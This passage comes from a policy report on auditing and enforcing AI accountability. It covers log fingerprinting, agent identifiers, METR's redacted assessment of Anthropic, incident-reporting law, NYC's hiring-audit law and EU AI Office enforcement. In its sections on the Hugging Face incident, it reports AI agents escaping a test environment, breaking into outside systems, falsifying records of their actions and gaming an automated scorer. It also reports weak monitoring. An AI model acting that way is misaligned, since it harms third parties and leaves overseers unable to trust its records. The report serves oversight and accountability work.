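The fingerprint protects the records only once it reaches someone the shop doesn't control. If the shop sends a fingerprint every hour, it can still rewrite entries made since the last one. A payment the shop never recorded leaves no gap in the chain to show that it's missing.

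The chain also cannot show that an entry was true when somebody wrote it. Suppose the agent pays £450 but records £45. The fingerprints are then 120, 765 and 795 from the start, so the auditor receives 795 and the log passes every later check. Only a separate record, such as the bank statement, would show that the entry was false.

### Deleting personal data

Logs of an AI system often record people's illnesses, debts or messages. The EU's GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than necessary and gives people a right to have it erased, with exceptions such as records that another law requires. Deleting data seems to conflict with keeping a chain of fingerprints, because removing one entry makes it impossible to recalculate the rest.

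The usual solution is to store the text separately and put only its fingerprint in the chain. The organisation can then delete the text without breaking the chain. An investigator can still see when an entry was made, but not what it contained.

Anyone can work out a predictable entry from its fingerprint. If a medical log can contain only "positive" or "negative", they can calculate both fingerprints and see which one matches. To prevent this, the software adds a long random number to each entry before calculating the fingerprint, and deletes the number along with the text.

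Deleting a record destroys evidence, and no technique can avoid that. A patient who asks a clinic to erase a chatbot conversation may later want to prove what the chatbot advised. The clinic could at least warn patients of this before deleting the conversation.

### Whose agent was it?

A company that receives a request from an AI agent may see only a network address and an account name, which may not reveal who runs the agent. An agent identifier is a credential sent with each request that names the operator, and ideally the model version and the particular copy of the agent. The operator signs it with a secret key, and the recipient checks the signature with a matching public key. As long as the secret key hasn't been compromised, the operator can't plausibly deny having sent the request.

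Each copy of an AI agent needs its own identifier. If 40 copies of a purchasing agent share one, the log will mix their actions together, and an investigator may be unable to tell which copy made a mistake.

An agent that breaks the rules might leave out its identifier or use someone else's. A website could refuse requests that lack an identifier, but that would also shut out people with good reasons to remain anonymous. Identifiers are therefore more useful for tracing ordinary mistakes than for catching an agent that conceals its identity.

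Identifiers also create a privacy problem. If someone's personal assistant shows the same identifier to a pharmacy, a bank and a dating site, the three can combine what they know about that person. A different identifier for each site would prevent this, if the operator keeps a list linking them and reveals a link only when a court or regulator demands it. The operator then has to keep the list for as long as the logs, and the list would be an obvious target for thieves.

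### Levels of outside access

Good records are no help to an outsider who can't read them. Outsiders' access ranges from what anyone can see to what a company's own investigators can see:

| Access | What the outsider can use | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Published documents and the product's answers | How the model behaves in tests that anyone can run |
| Technical | The model with its reasoning visible, or with some safeguards off | What the model can do behind its usual limits |
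| Selected records | Documents and staff that the company chooses | Whether the company's account fits this evidence |
| Internal | Records and staff that the outsider chooses | Whether the company left anything out |
| Full investigation | All of these, the models involved and their training data | Why the incident happened |

When METR (2026) assessed how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, it could use the model for ten working days and see selected records. But it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

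According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to have much more access after a serious incident. They should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also remove parts of the training data and retrain a model to see whether its behaviour changes. METR accepts that this could take months, and suggests publishing a narrower first investigation sooner.

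Companies have a legitimate security reason to limit access, because an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. In its August security update, METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key for using public models, and in May they had probed its systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. Letting evaluators work on the company's premises and computers reduces this risk, but gives the company more control over the evaluators.

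### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

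Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to say that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

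Readers therefore know that a lot is missing, but they can't repeat the reasoning. This matters because, as METR acknowledges, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published numbers are inconclusive too. Bot Mutiny reports that an index of test scores gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, but other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, because publishing details that helped other developers move faster could increase the risk METR was assessing. But a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing, and only people who have seen the evidence can tell the difference. A regulator could read the full version in confidence and say publicly whether the redactions were justified.

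METR's access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August, Anthropic had said in a public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR could read, put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

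METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public report alone did not show how close the private estimate was to that threshold.

### Who pays, who sets the scope and who may redact

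Evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR does well on the financial part of that standard. According to its website, it is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies for these assessments, although they give it free use of their models, which it also needs for its other research.

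Independence depends on more than money. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre alongside some of them. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can end its access at any time.

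The last objection is the hardest to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some governments place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. METR's later disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold suggests that an evaluator without legal powers can still be useful, because it can tell the public that it disagrees. But Anthropic decides how much of the evidence the public sees.

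The choice of which questions to investigate can matter as much as the right to redact the findings. If a company invites an evaluator to study its model but not its managers' decisions, the report can be honest and thorough yet omit the worst failure. Readers should therefore check what an investigation excluded before relying on its findings.

A standard procedure would leave companies less room to choose the questions. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) borrow the idea of assurance from accounting. An auditor compares a company's statements with its records. An assurance professional also examines how the company produced those records, and can do so before anything goes wrong.

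Their procedure has four parts: a table of who should be responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, a list of interview questions for checking whether those people did their jobs, a scoring guide for comparing the system with good practice, and a template for reporting the results with recommendations. The table is especially helpful for working out who approved what, because it shows whose approval should be in the records. The interviews are meant to include people the system affects as well as engineers.

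The researchers tried the procedure on a tool that labels business documents at a large private firm and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed six experts. They found early evidence that the procedure works in different organisations and can identify problems specific to each system. But they were testing their own design on only two systems, and they don't claim to have shown that a better process causes better outcomes. They call for larger and longer studies. A common procedure also can't force a company to give outsiders access.

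### Protecting people who speak up

Employees often know about a problem long before any outsider. California's SB 53 bans frontier developers from punishing employees who warn the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, but it covers only those whose work involves assessing or managing such risks. Other employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking and so may not cover a warning about a dangerous but legal decision. The EU's whistleblower rules extend to breaches of the AI Act and also protect contractors and former staff.

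A whistleblower who is legally protected from dismissal still needs evidence, and an employee who copies internal records to prove a claim may face a separate dispute over confidentiality. If the company keeps good logs, the employee can instead tell a regulator which records to demand.

Outside researchers testing whether a hiring system discriminates may have to send in invented applicants, which many websites' terms forbid. The company can close their accounts or sue. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith research into security flaws, but that policy doesn't stop private lawsuits, and a test for discrimination may not count as security research. A law could protect researchers who avoid real people's data, do no damage and give the company a short time to fix dangerous faults before publishing.

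When researchers work with a company's data, a contract can protect them by denying the company a veto, as in the pymetrics hiring study. But a company that expects bad results can refuse to sign.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and falsified some of the records of their own actions. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives most of these dates:

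| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11–13 July | The attack reaches its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
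| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 29 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical account, and OpenAI agrees terms with outside investigators |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish separate reports |

The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI understood what had happened. OpenAI later accepted that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. According to Forlini, OpenAI's 37-page report leaves out the exact prompt the company gave the agents and contains less technical evidence than Hugging Face's report.

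Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the outside investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about its terms. OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, including one that OpenAI had asked for. The investigators could not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in went, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were.

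Answering these questions would do the most to hold OpenAI to account. OpenAI has also said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that they continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. Both fell outside the agreed dates or questions.

The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it limited how much of the agents' reasoning the investigators could quote. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions marked in the text.

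The investigators also admit they knew that METR depends on good relations with developers and that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

### What six days on site could establish

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, for six days in all, after they pointed out gaps in the data. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third they received 1,196, chosen by a broader search, with some overlap. METR says it substantially expanded and revised its report after each return visit. A single visit would have produced a less reliable report, and readers might not have known that.

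Even the larger set had gaps. The investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. With a sample of 100, even if they had traced every message, up to about 3 per cent of the relevant messages could plausibly have come from agents outside the data. Many transcripts also lacked some of their agent's activity, so the investigators estimate that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' total activity.

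The transcripts had no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said that it couldn't reconstruct them all in the time available. The investigators estimated the times and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. The agents had also chosen their own names, and the investigators thought until their third visit that one of these names referred to a phase of a project. Reliable identifiers and timestamps from the start would have saved the investigators this work.

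At least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries. The ones the investigators found were all small tests and easy to spot, but they can't rule out better-hidden ones. A chain of fingerprints would not have revealed such entries, because they were false from the start. OpenAI collected the agents' messages on 20 July. By then, agents had enough control over its systems to edit or delete the messages. The investigators think it unlikely that the agents did so, but could have checked if OpenAI had regularly sent fingerprints to an outside party.

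The amount of text was also a problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If each of the 1,300 transcripts were only a million tokens long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one and 65,000 hours, or roughly 36 years of full-time work, to read them all. The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, making up about 5 per cent of the agents involved. It made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. It also tended to accept the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and described one deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators found no case in which it lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. If OpenAI had allowed it,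 they could have had another developer's model analyse some of the same transcripts and compared the results.

The investigators could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access to it. That was a sensible precaution straight after the incident, but it prevented them from testing what the model would have done in other circumstances.

### Whether anyone had to report it

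California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara. This is consistent with SB 53, which counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and nobody has reported that the break-in hurt anyone.

The law's clause on deception comes closer to applying, since the agents falsified records. But that clause concerns a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agents mostly wanted to fool an automated scoring program and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. A state can hardly enforce that distinction unless someone has read the transcripts.

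OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, as the Code of Practice requires after a serious cybersecurity breach. But Bastians and Herbosch warn that later incidents may fall outside the EU's rules.

About 95 per cent of the agents in this case ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. If only the research model had been involved, a developer could have argued that the incident had nothing to do with any model on the EU market, even though Hugging Face would have suffered the same break-in. A reporting duty should therefore depend on what an AI system did and to whom, not on whether the developer sells it.

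### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, makes seven recommendations for reporting laws. The Hugging Face case supports most of them:

| Recommendation | What happened in this case |
|---|---|
| Include near misses | Warning signs appeared weeks before the attack |
| Include training, testing and internal use | The agents were in an internal test |
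| Require independent investigation of serious cases | OpenAI invited investigators voluntarily and set limits on their work |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent acted | OpenAI identified its own agents four days after Hugging Face's disclosure |
| Specify what data developers must keep | Transcripts had gaps and no times for individual actions |
| Try out legal protection for early, candid reports | OpenAI disclosed its role a day after finding the evidence, without such protection |
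| Require plans to fix failures, and check them | The outside investigators could not assess OpenAI's fixes |

The second recommendation has the strongest support, because without it a law can fail to cover the incident at all. The third would also have made a large difference, because an authority that set the questions could have asked why OpenAI's monitoring failed. But there are few qualified investigators, and those at METR depend on the goodwill of the companies they would be investigating. A legal duty would need public money for investigators and a legal right of entry. Otherwise, companies would choose the investigating firm friendliest to them.

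*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, as incidents, and lists uses for reports of them, such as finding new risks and testing safeguards. OpenAI has said that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, nearly two weeks before the main attack. A report of that access might have prompted somebody to ask about the rest of the test environment. But a duty to report near misses is harder to meet than a duty to report actual harm, because the company has to notice them first, and OpenAI failed for days to notice an actual attack.

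There could also be far too many reports. The Decoder reports that METR has already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and a looser definition would cover many more. Developers could send monthly totals for minor events and full reports only when an agent gets past a security barrier or interferes with its own records.

The data rules should cover the model as well as the logs. If a law required developers to preserve transcripts but let them delete the model, investigators could not reproduce what happened. OpenAI could keep the research model secure and still let investigators run it on isolated computers under supervision.

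Legal protection for companies that report early is the most debatable recommendation. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes shielding developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, because fear of lawsuits discourages disclosure. METR's worry about scaring companies away suggests that this fear matters. But Hugging Face did nothing to cause the break-in it had to deal with, and it should not lose the right to compensation because OpenAI was honest about it. A narrower rule could stop regulators from using the report itself as grounds for a fine, while leaving victims free to sue over the damage. GovAI sensibly suggests a pilot, since nobody yet knows whether such a rule would bring in more reports or only reduce the legal risk for companies that would have reported anyway.

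OpenAI says it has since improved its monitoring and the isolation of its tests. These are the right things to fix, but the investigators had no chance to check the changes.

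## Turning findings into corrections and penalties

After an alarm or a report to a regulator, somebody still has to decide that the finding is serious, stop or change the system, and make up for the harm already done. The company usually makes these decisions before any authority gets involved, so its own rules matter as much as the law.

### From alarm to action

The most important rule is a threshold that the organisation writes down before it sees any results. Suppose an employer uses a system that shortlists job applicants. Each month it divides the shortlisting rate for people over 50 by the rate for younger people. Its rule is to switch the system off if this ratio is below 0.80 for two months in a row. Another employer gets the same results but has no written rule:

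| Month | Ratio | Employer with a rule | Employer without a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0.84 | No action | No action |
| April | 0.78 | Notes a first warning | Decides that 0.80 is only a rule of thumb and adopts 0.75 |
| May | 0.76 | Switches the system off | No action, because 0.76 is above 0.75 |
| June | 0.74 | System is already off | Decides that single months are unreliable and adopts a three-month average, which is 0.76 |

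The employer chose each new limit after seeing a result that would have forced it to act. Each decision in the last column is defensible on its own, because monthly figures vary by chance and 0.80 is a rule of thumb. But the employer can keep changing the limit as long as someone can think of another reason.

If 2,000 people over 50 apply each month and the employer shortlists 15 per cent of younger applicants, equal rates would put 300 older applicants on the shortlist. At June's ratio the employer would shortlist 222, so each month of delay would mean 78 fewer older applicants shortlisted.

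An organisation with good reason to change a threshold should apply the new one only to later months, record the date and reason for the change, and get approval from someone outside the team that runs the system.

The rule also has to name a person who can switch the system off without asking anyone else, and a deputy for weekends and holidays. If a committee has to agree first, the system keeps running until the committee meets. The deadline should start when the alarm goes off, because staff can argue about the cause for weeks. A hospital might allow one day to contain a problem and 30 days to repair it, and keep the system off if the repair isn't ready by then.

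Finally, somebody who did not make the repair has to check it with new data. This can take longer than managers expect. Suppose the employer retrains its system and the ratio in the first week is 0.95, based on 500 older applicants and 2,500 younger ones. The margin of error is about 0.22, so the true ratio could still be as low as 0.73. After a month, with four times as many applicants, the margin is about 0.11, and the same result would show that the ratio is above 0.80.

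### Choosing a correction

The right correction depends on the cause of the problem and on who has already suffered from it:

| Correction | When it helps | What it can leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback to an earlier version | An update caused the problem | The old version may have other faults, or may no longer suit current conditions |
| Restriction | The fault affects one use, group or tool | Users may find a way around the limit |
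| Retraining | The model learned an outdated or biased pattern | The new model can learn the same pattern if the data still contains it |
| Withdrawal | No quick repair is safe enough | Copies that people have downloaded keep working |
| Notice and redress | People have already lost money, work or treatment | The system itself stays the same |

OpenAI could roll GPT-4o back within days because the earlier version still existed and worked. But if rising interest rates make a bank's model fail, the bank has no earlier version that would do better.

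Redress is the easiest correction for organisations to forget, because the problem seems solved once the system is repaired. It can also be hard to decide who should get it. From April to June, the employer without a rule shortlisted 216 fewer older applicants than equal rates would have produced. Nobody can identify those 216 people, because the figure describes a group. The employer could instead have people review the applications of everyone over 50 whom the system rejected in those months, and invite the suitable ones to apply again, but only if it kept the applications.

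### The EU duty to correct

Article 20 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to act immediately if it has reason to think the system breaches the Act. The developer must bring the system into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers systems that customers already have. The developer must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, its deployers and importers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the developer must investigate the causes, together with any deployer that reported the problem, and inform the authorities.

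The words "reason to consider" mean a developer can't escape the duty by refusing to draw an obvious conclusion from its own data. But Article 20 doesn't require anyone to test whether the repair worked or to notify the people harmed by the system.

The duty is part of the high-risk rules that the EU has postponed, so it will not apply to hiring and lending systems until December 2027. A law that has been in force for more than three years gives better evidence of how enforcement works in practice.

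### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor compare the results by race and sex every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and examined 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. A later search by Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had similar results. They collected all the public audits they could find by November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for roughly ten companies in the Fortune 500, a list of the 500 largest US companies.

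These numbers suggest mass disobedience but don't prove it, because the law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human decisions. Under the city's rules, the employer must rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions. One employer may therefore need an audit while another using the same software does not. Each employer decides for itself whether its use meets the definition.

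An employer that has published nothing may therefore have no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may have done the audit, disliked the result and kept it private. A job seeker looking at the employer's website can't tell which. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law.

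We can learn little about compliance from the 18 audits unless we know how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers. The compliance rate would be 90 per cent if 20 employers used one, but 9 per cent if 200 did.

The published results are also hard to interpret. Nearly every audit reported ratios above 0.8, the level below which US regulators may suspect discrimination. The tools may be that even-handed, or employers with worse results may have decided not to publish them. The law sets no limit on the size of the gap, so it would not have required those employers to change anything. But publishing the results could have given rejected applicants and federal regulators evidence for a discrimination claim.

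Such a claim can cost far more than breaking Local Law 144. One violation a day for a year would cost at most 365 × $1,500 = $547,500. The law does not specify whether violations are counted per tool, job advertisement or applicant, so the true maximum is unclear.

### What the State Comptroller found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings.

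When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about automated hiring tools, 75 per cent never reached the department. The department had reviewed audits published by 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The department did not use its workbook for these checks or consult the city's technology office, although it could have done both.

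Rejected applicants rarely know that software ranked them or whether the law covered its use, so few would complain even if every call got through. Better checks of published audits would help, but they would miss every employer that published nothing.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including training for its staff and demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate. Its current commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at a federal agency. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new data analysis division. The warning also advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

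The larger weakness is in the law, which, according to *Null Compliance*, gives the department no power to look for violations on its own initiative. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas (legal demands for evidence), though the department mostly enforces consumer law. The city could remove much of the doubt by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses an automated hiring tool, and to explain why if it thinks the law doesn't apply. An employer that wanted to hide a tool would then have to make a false statement instead of staying silent.

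The EU could face a similar problem, because developers can also conclude that their system is not high-risk even though it serves a sensitive purpose. The original Digital Omnibus proposal, in a document from the Council of the EU, was meant to reduce the registration burden for developers who reach that conclusion about narrow or procedural tasks. That burden is small compared with the value of registration, which gives an authority a list of the decisions it may want to check.

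### Rite Aid and monitoring as a remedy

An authority can also impose monitoring on a particular company after something has gone wrong. In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain. From 2012 to 2020, the company had used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of earlier shoplifting or other misconduct.

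According to the FTC's complaint, the system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. False matches were more likely in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had failed to test the system's accuracy before use or monitor it afterwards. In one case, one stored image set off more than 900 alerts in five days at more than 130 shops. No customer could have visited them all in that time, so even a daily count of alerts per image would have revealed the fault.

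The order banned Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance in its shops. The company had to delete the images it had collected and any models built from them. If it used an automated biometric security system in future, it would have to test the system before use and regularly afterwards, tell customers about it and investigate their complaints. It would have to stop using the system if it could not control the risks. The settlement included no fine.

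This order is stricter than Local Law 144 in the most important way, because it would oblige the company to act on a bad result. But the FTC imposed it only after the company had used the technology for eight years. Nobody will learn how well the order would have worked, because Rite Aid filed for bankruptcy for a second time in May 2025 and closed its last shops that October, more than three years before the ban was due to end.

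### The EU AI Office's first requests

The European Commission's AI Office has had much broader powers over developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models and order a developer to reduce a risk, according to the law firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, wherever the developer is headquartered, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

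The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For one with a turnover of €100 million, 3 per cent is only €3 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 15 per cent of its turnover. The Commission can also fine a developer just for refusing to provide information, so refusing is riskier for a developer than for an employer in New York.

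The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes that the office expected developers to have their documentation ready. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55, such as incident reporting.

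By 1 September the Commission had written to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The Commission did not name them. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One security question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

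Anyone can now use an online tool to complain about AI systems that the office supervises. Whistleblowers and companies that build on another developer's model have separate channels, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These channels could bring in evidence that developers leave out of their answers, if the office has enough staff to follow it up. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 staff to monitor AI companies, about one for each company that received a request.

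### The possible cases against OpenAI and Anthropic

The first serious test of these powers concerns AI agents that escaped from evaluations. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

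By 6 December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation into either company, although news reports had described it as "investigating" both since October. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had broken into any EU-based organisation.

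The outcome may depend on the AI Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market, because both companies' agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such failures.

Both sides have a reasonable argument. Developers need room to test dangerous abilities, and a law that punished every bad result would discourage the tests. But the case for exempting tests is weaker when they affect people who never agreed to take part. OpenAI's case is also weaker because some of its agents ran on a released model.

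The question also affects Google, which disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). If the exemption covers all such cases, the Commission may have no power to fine anyone for them.

### The paperwork objection

The main objection to monitoring duties is that they produce paperwork without making systems safer. Companies hire consultants and file reports but leave their systems unchanged, and engineers spend time describing faults that they could spend fixing them.

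Local Law 144 supports this objection. Employers have to pay for an audit, but they don't have to change anything if the result is bad. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also let the auditor decide how to examine the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors could therefore give different accounts of the same tool. *Null Compliance* concluded that nobody could tell whether the law was reducing discrimination or increasing it.

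However, the objection is much weaker as an argument against keeping records at all. Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had trouble because OpenAI's records were incomplete. Paperwork also includes the log that lets a hospital find every patient who received a faulty result.

One way to judge a monitoring document is to ask what anyone would do differently because of it. A monthly table of error rates passes this test if a bad figure leads to the system being switched off, but a 60-page description of the company's commitment to fairness probably doesn't. Regulators could apply the test by picking ten past alarms at random and asking to see who received each one, what that person decided, how long it took and whether the repair worked. A company that monitors its system could answer from existing records, which a company with only a written plan wouldn't have.

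### Why penalties can discourage looking

Penalties may also discourage companies from looking for problems, which *Null Compliance* describes as deliberate ignorance. An employer that never audits its hiring tool has no audit document that a rejected applicant's lawyer could use, so it may prefer to accept the law's small fine for not auditing.

The incentive can be written as a comparison of costs. Let M be the cost of monitoring, q the chance that the system has a serious problem, and p the chance that outsiders discover an existing problem if the company doesn't look. F is the penalty if outsiders discover it, and G is the penalty if the company finds and reports it first. Looking is cheaper than not looking if

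M + q × G < q × p × F.

Suppose monitoring costs a company €50,000, the chance of a problem is 25 per cent, outsiders would discover one problem in ten, and the penalty for a problem they discover is €10 million. The expected cost of not monitoring is 0.25 × 0.1 × €10 million = €250,000. Monitoring and reporting any problem costs less only if the penalty after a voluntary report is below €800,000. If the company has to pay the full €10 million for a problem it reports itself, the expected cost of monitoring is €2.55 million, about ten times the cost of not monitoring.

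If outsiders discovered half of all problems, looking for problems would cost a company less than not looking, even if it faced a penalty of up to €4.8 million after reporting one. Complaint tools, whistleblower protection and access for outside researchers help find individual problems, and they also make it more expensive for companies not to look. A regulator can also penalise a company for failing to monitor, even if no one has been harmed.

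The calculation leaves out other reasons to look for faults. Many employees want to prevent harm whatever the fine, and a company that finds a fault early may avoid lawsuits and lost customers. But the calculation shows why raising fines alone can fail. If doubling F also doubles G, a company that expects to escape detection has even more reason not to look for faults.

### Safe harbours for early reports

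A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from a particular penalty if it meets set conditions, such as reporting a problem promptly. It is meant to lower G. At the time of the study, employers in New York had no such protection from federal discrimination law, so an employer that published an audit with bad results, as the city required, could be giving another authority evidence against itself.

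Too much protection causes a different problem. Suppose the company in the example could prevent the fault altogether by spending €200,000 on better design. Its expected costs would be:

| What the company does | No reduction for reporting | Penalty of €700,000 after a report | No penalty after a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not look | €250,000 | €250,000 | €250,000 |
| Monitors and reports | €2,550,000 | €225,000 | €50,000 |
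| Prevents the problem | €200,000 | €200,000 | €200,000 |

If a company pays no penalty for a fault it reports, its cheapest choice is to release the flawed system, wait for the fault to appear and report it. If it still pays €700,000 after reporting, prevention is cheapest, and a company that fails to prevent the fault will still find it cheaper to report it than not to look for it. A regulator will never know these figures exactly, but the example is a good reason to reduce penalties for early reports rather than abolish them.

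A company that learns a newspaper is about to expose a problem could also report it the evening before publication and ask for leniency. A sensible rule would refuse leniency to a company that already knew an outsider had found the problem. It would also require the company to stop the harm, keep all its records and give a full account, and would withdraw leniency if the report turned out to be misleading.

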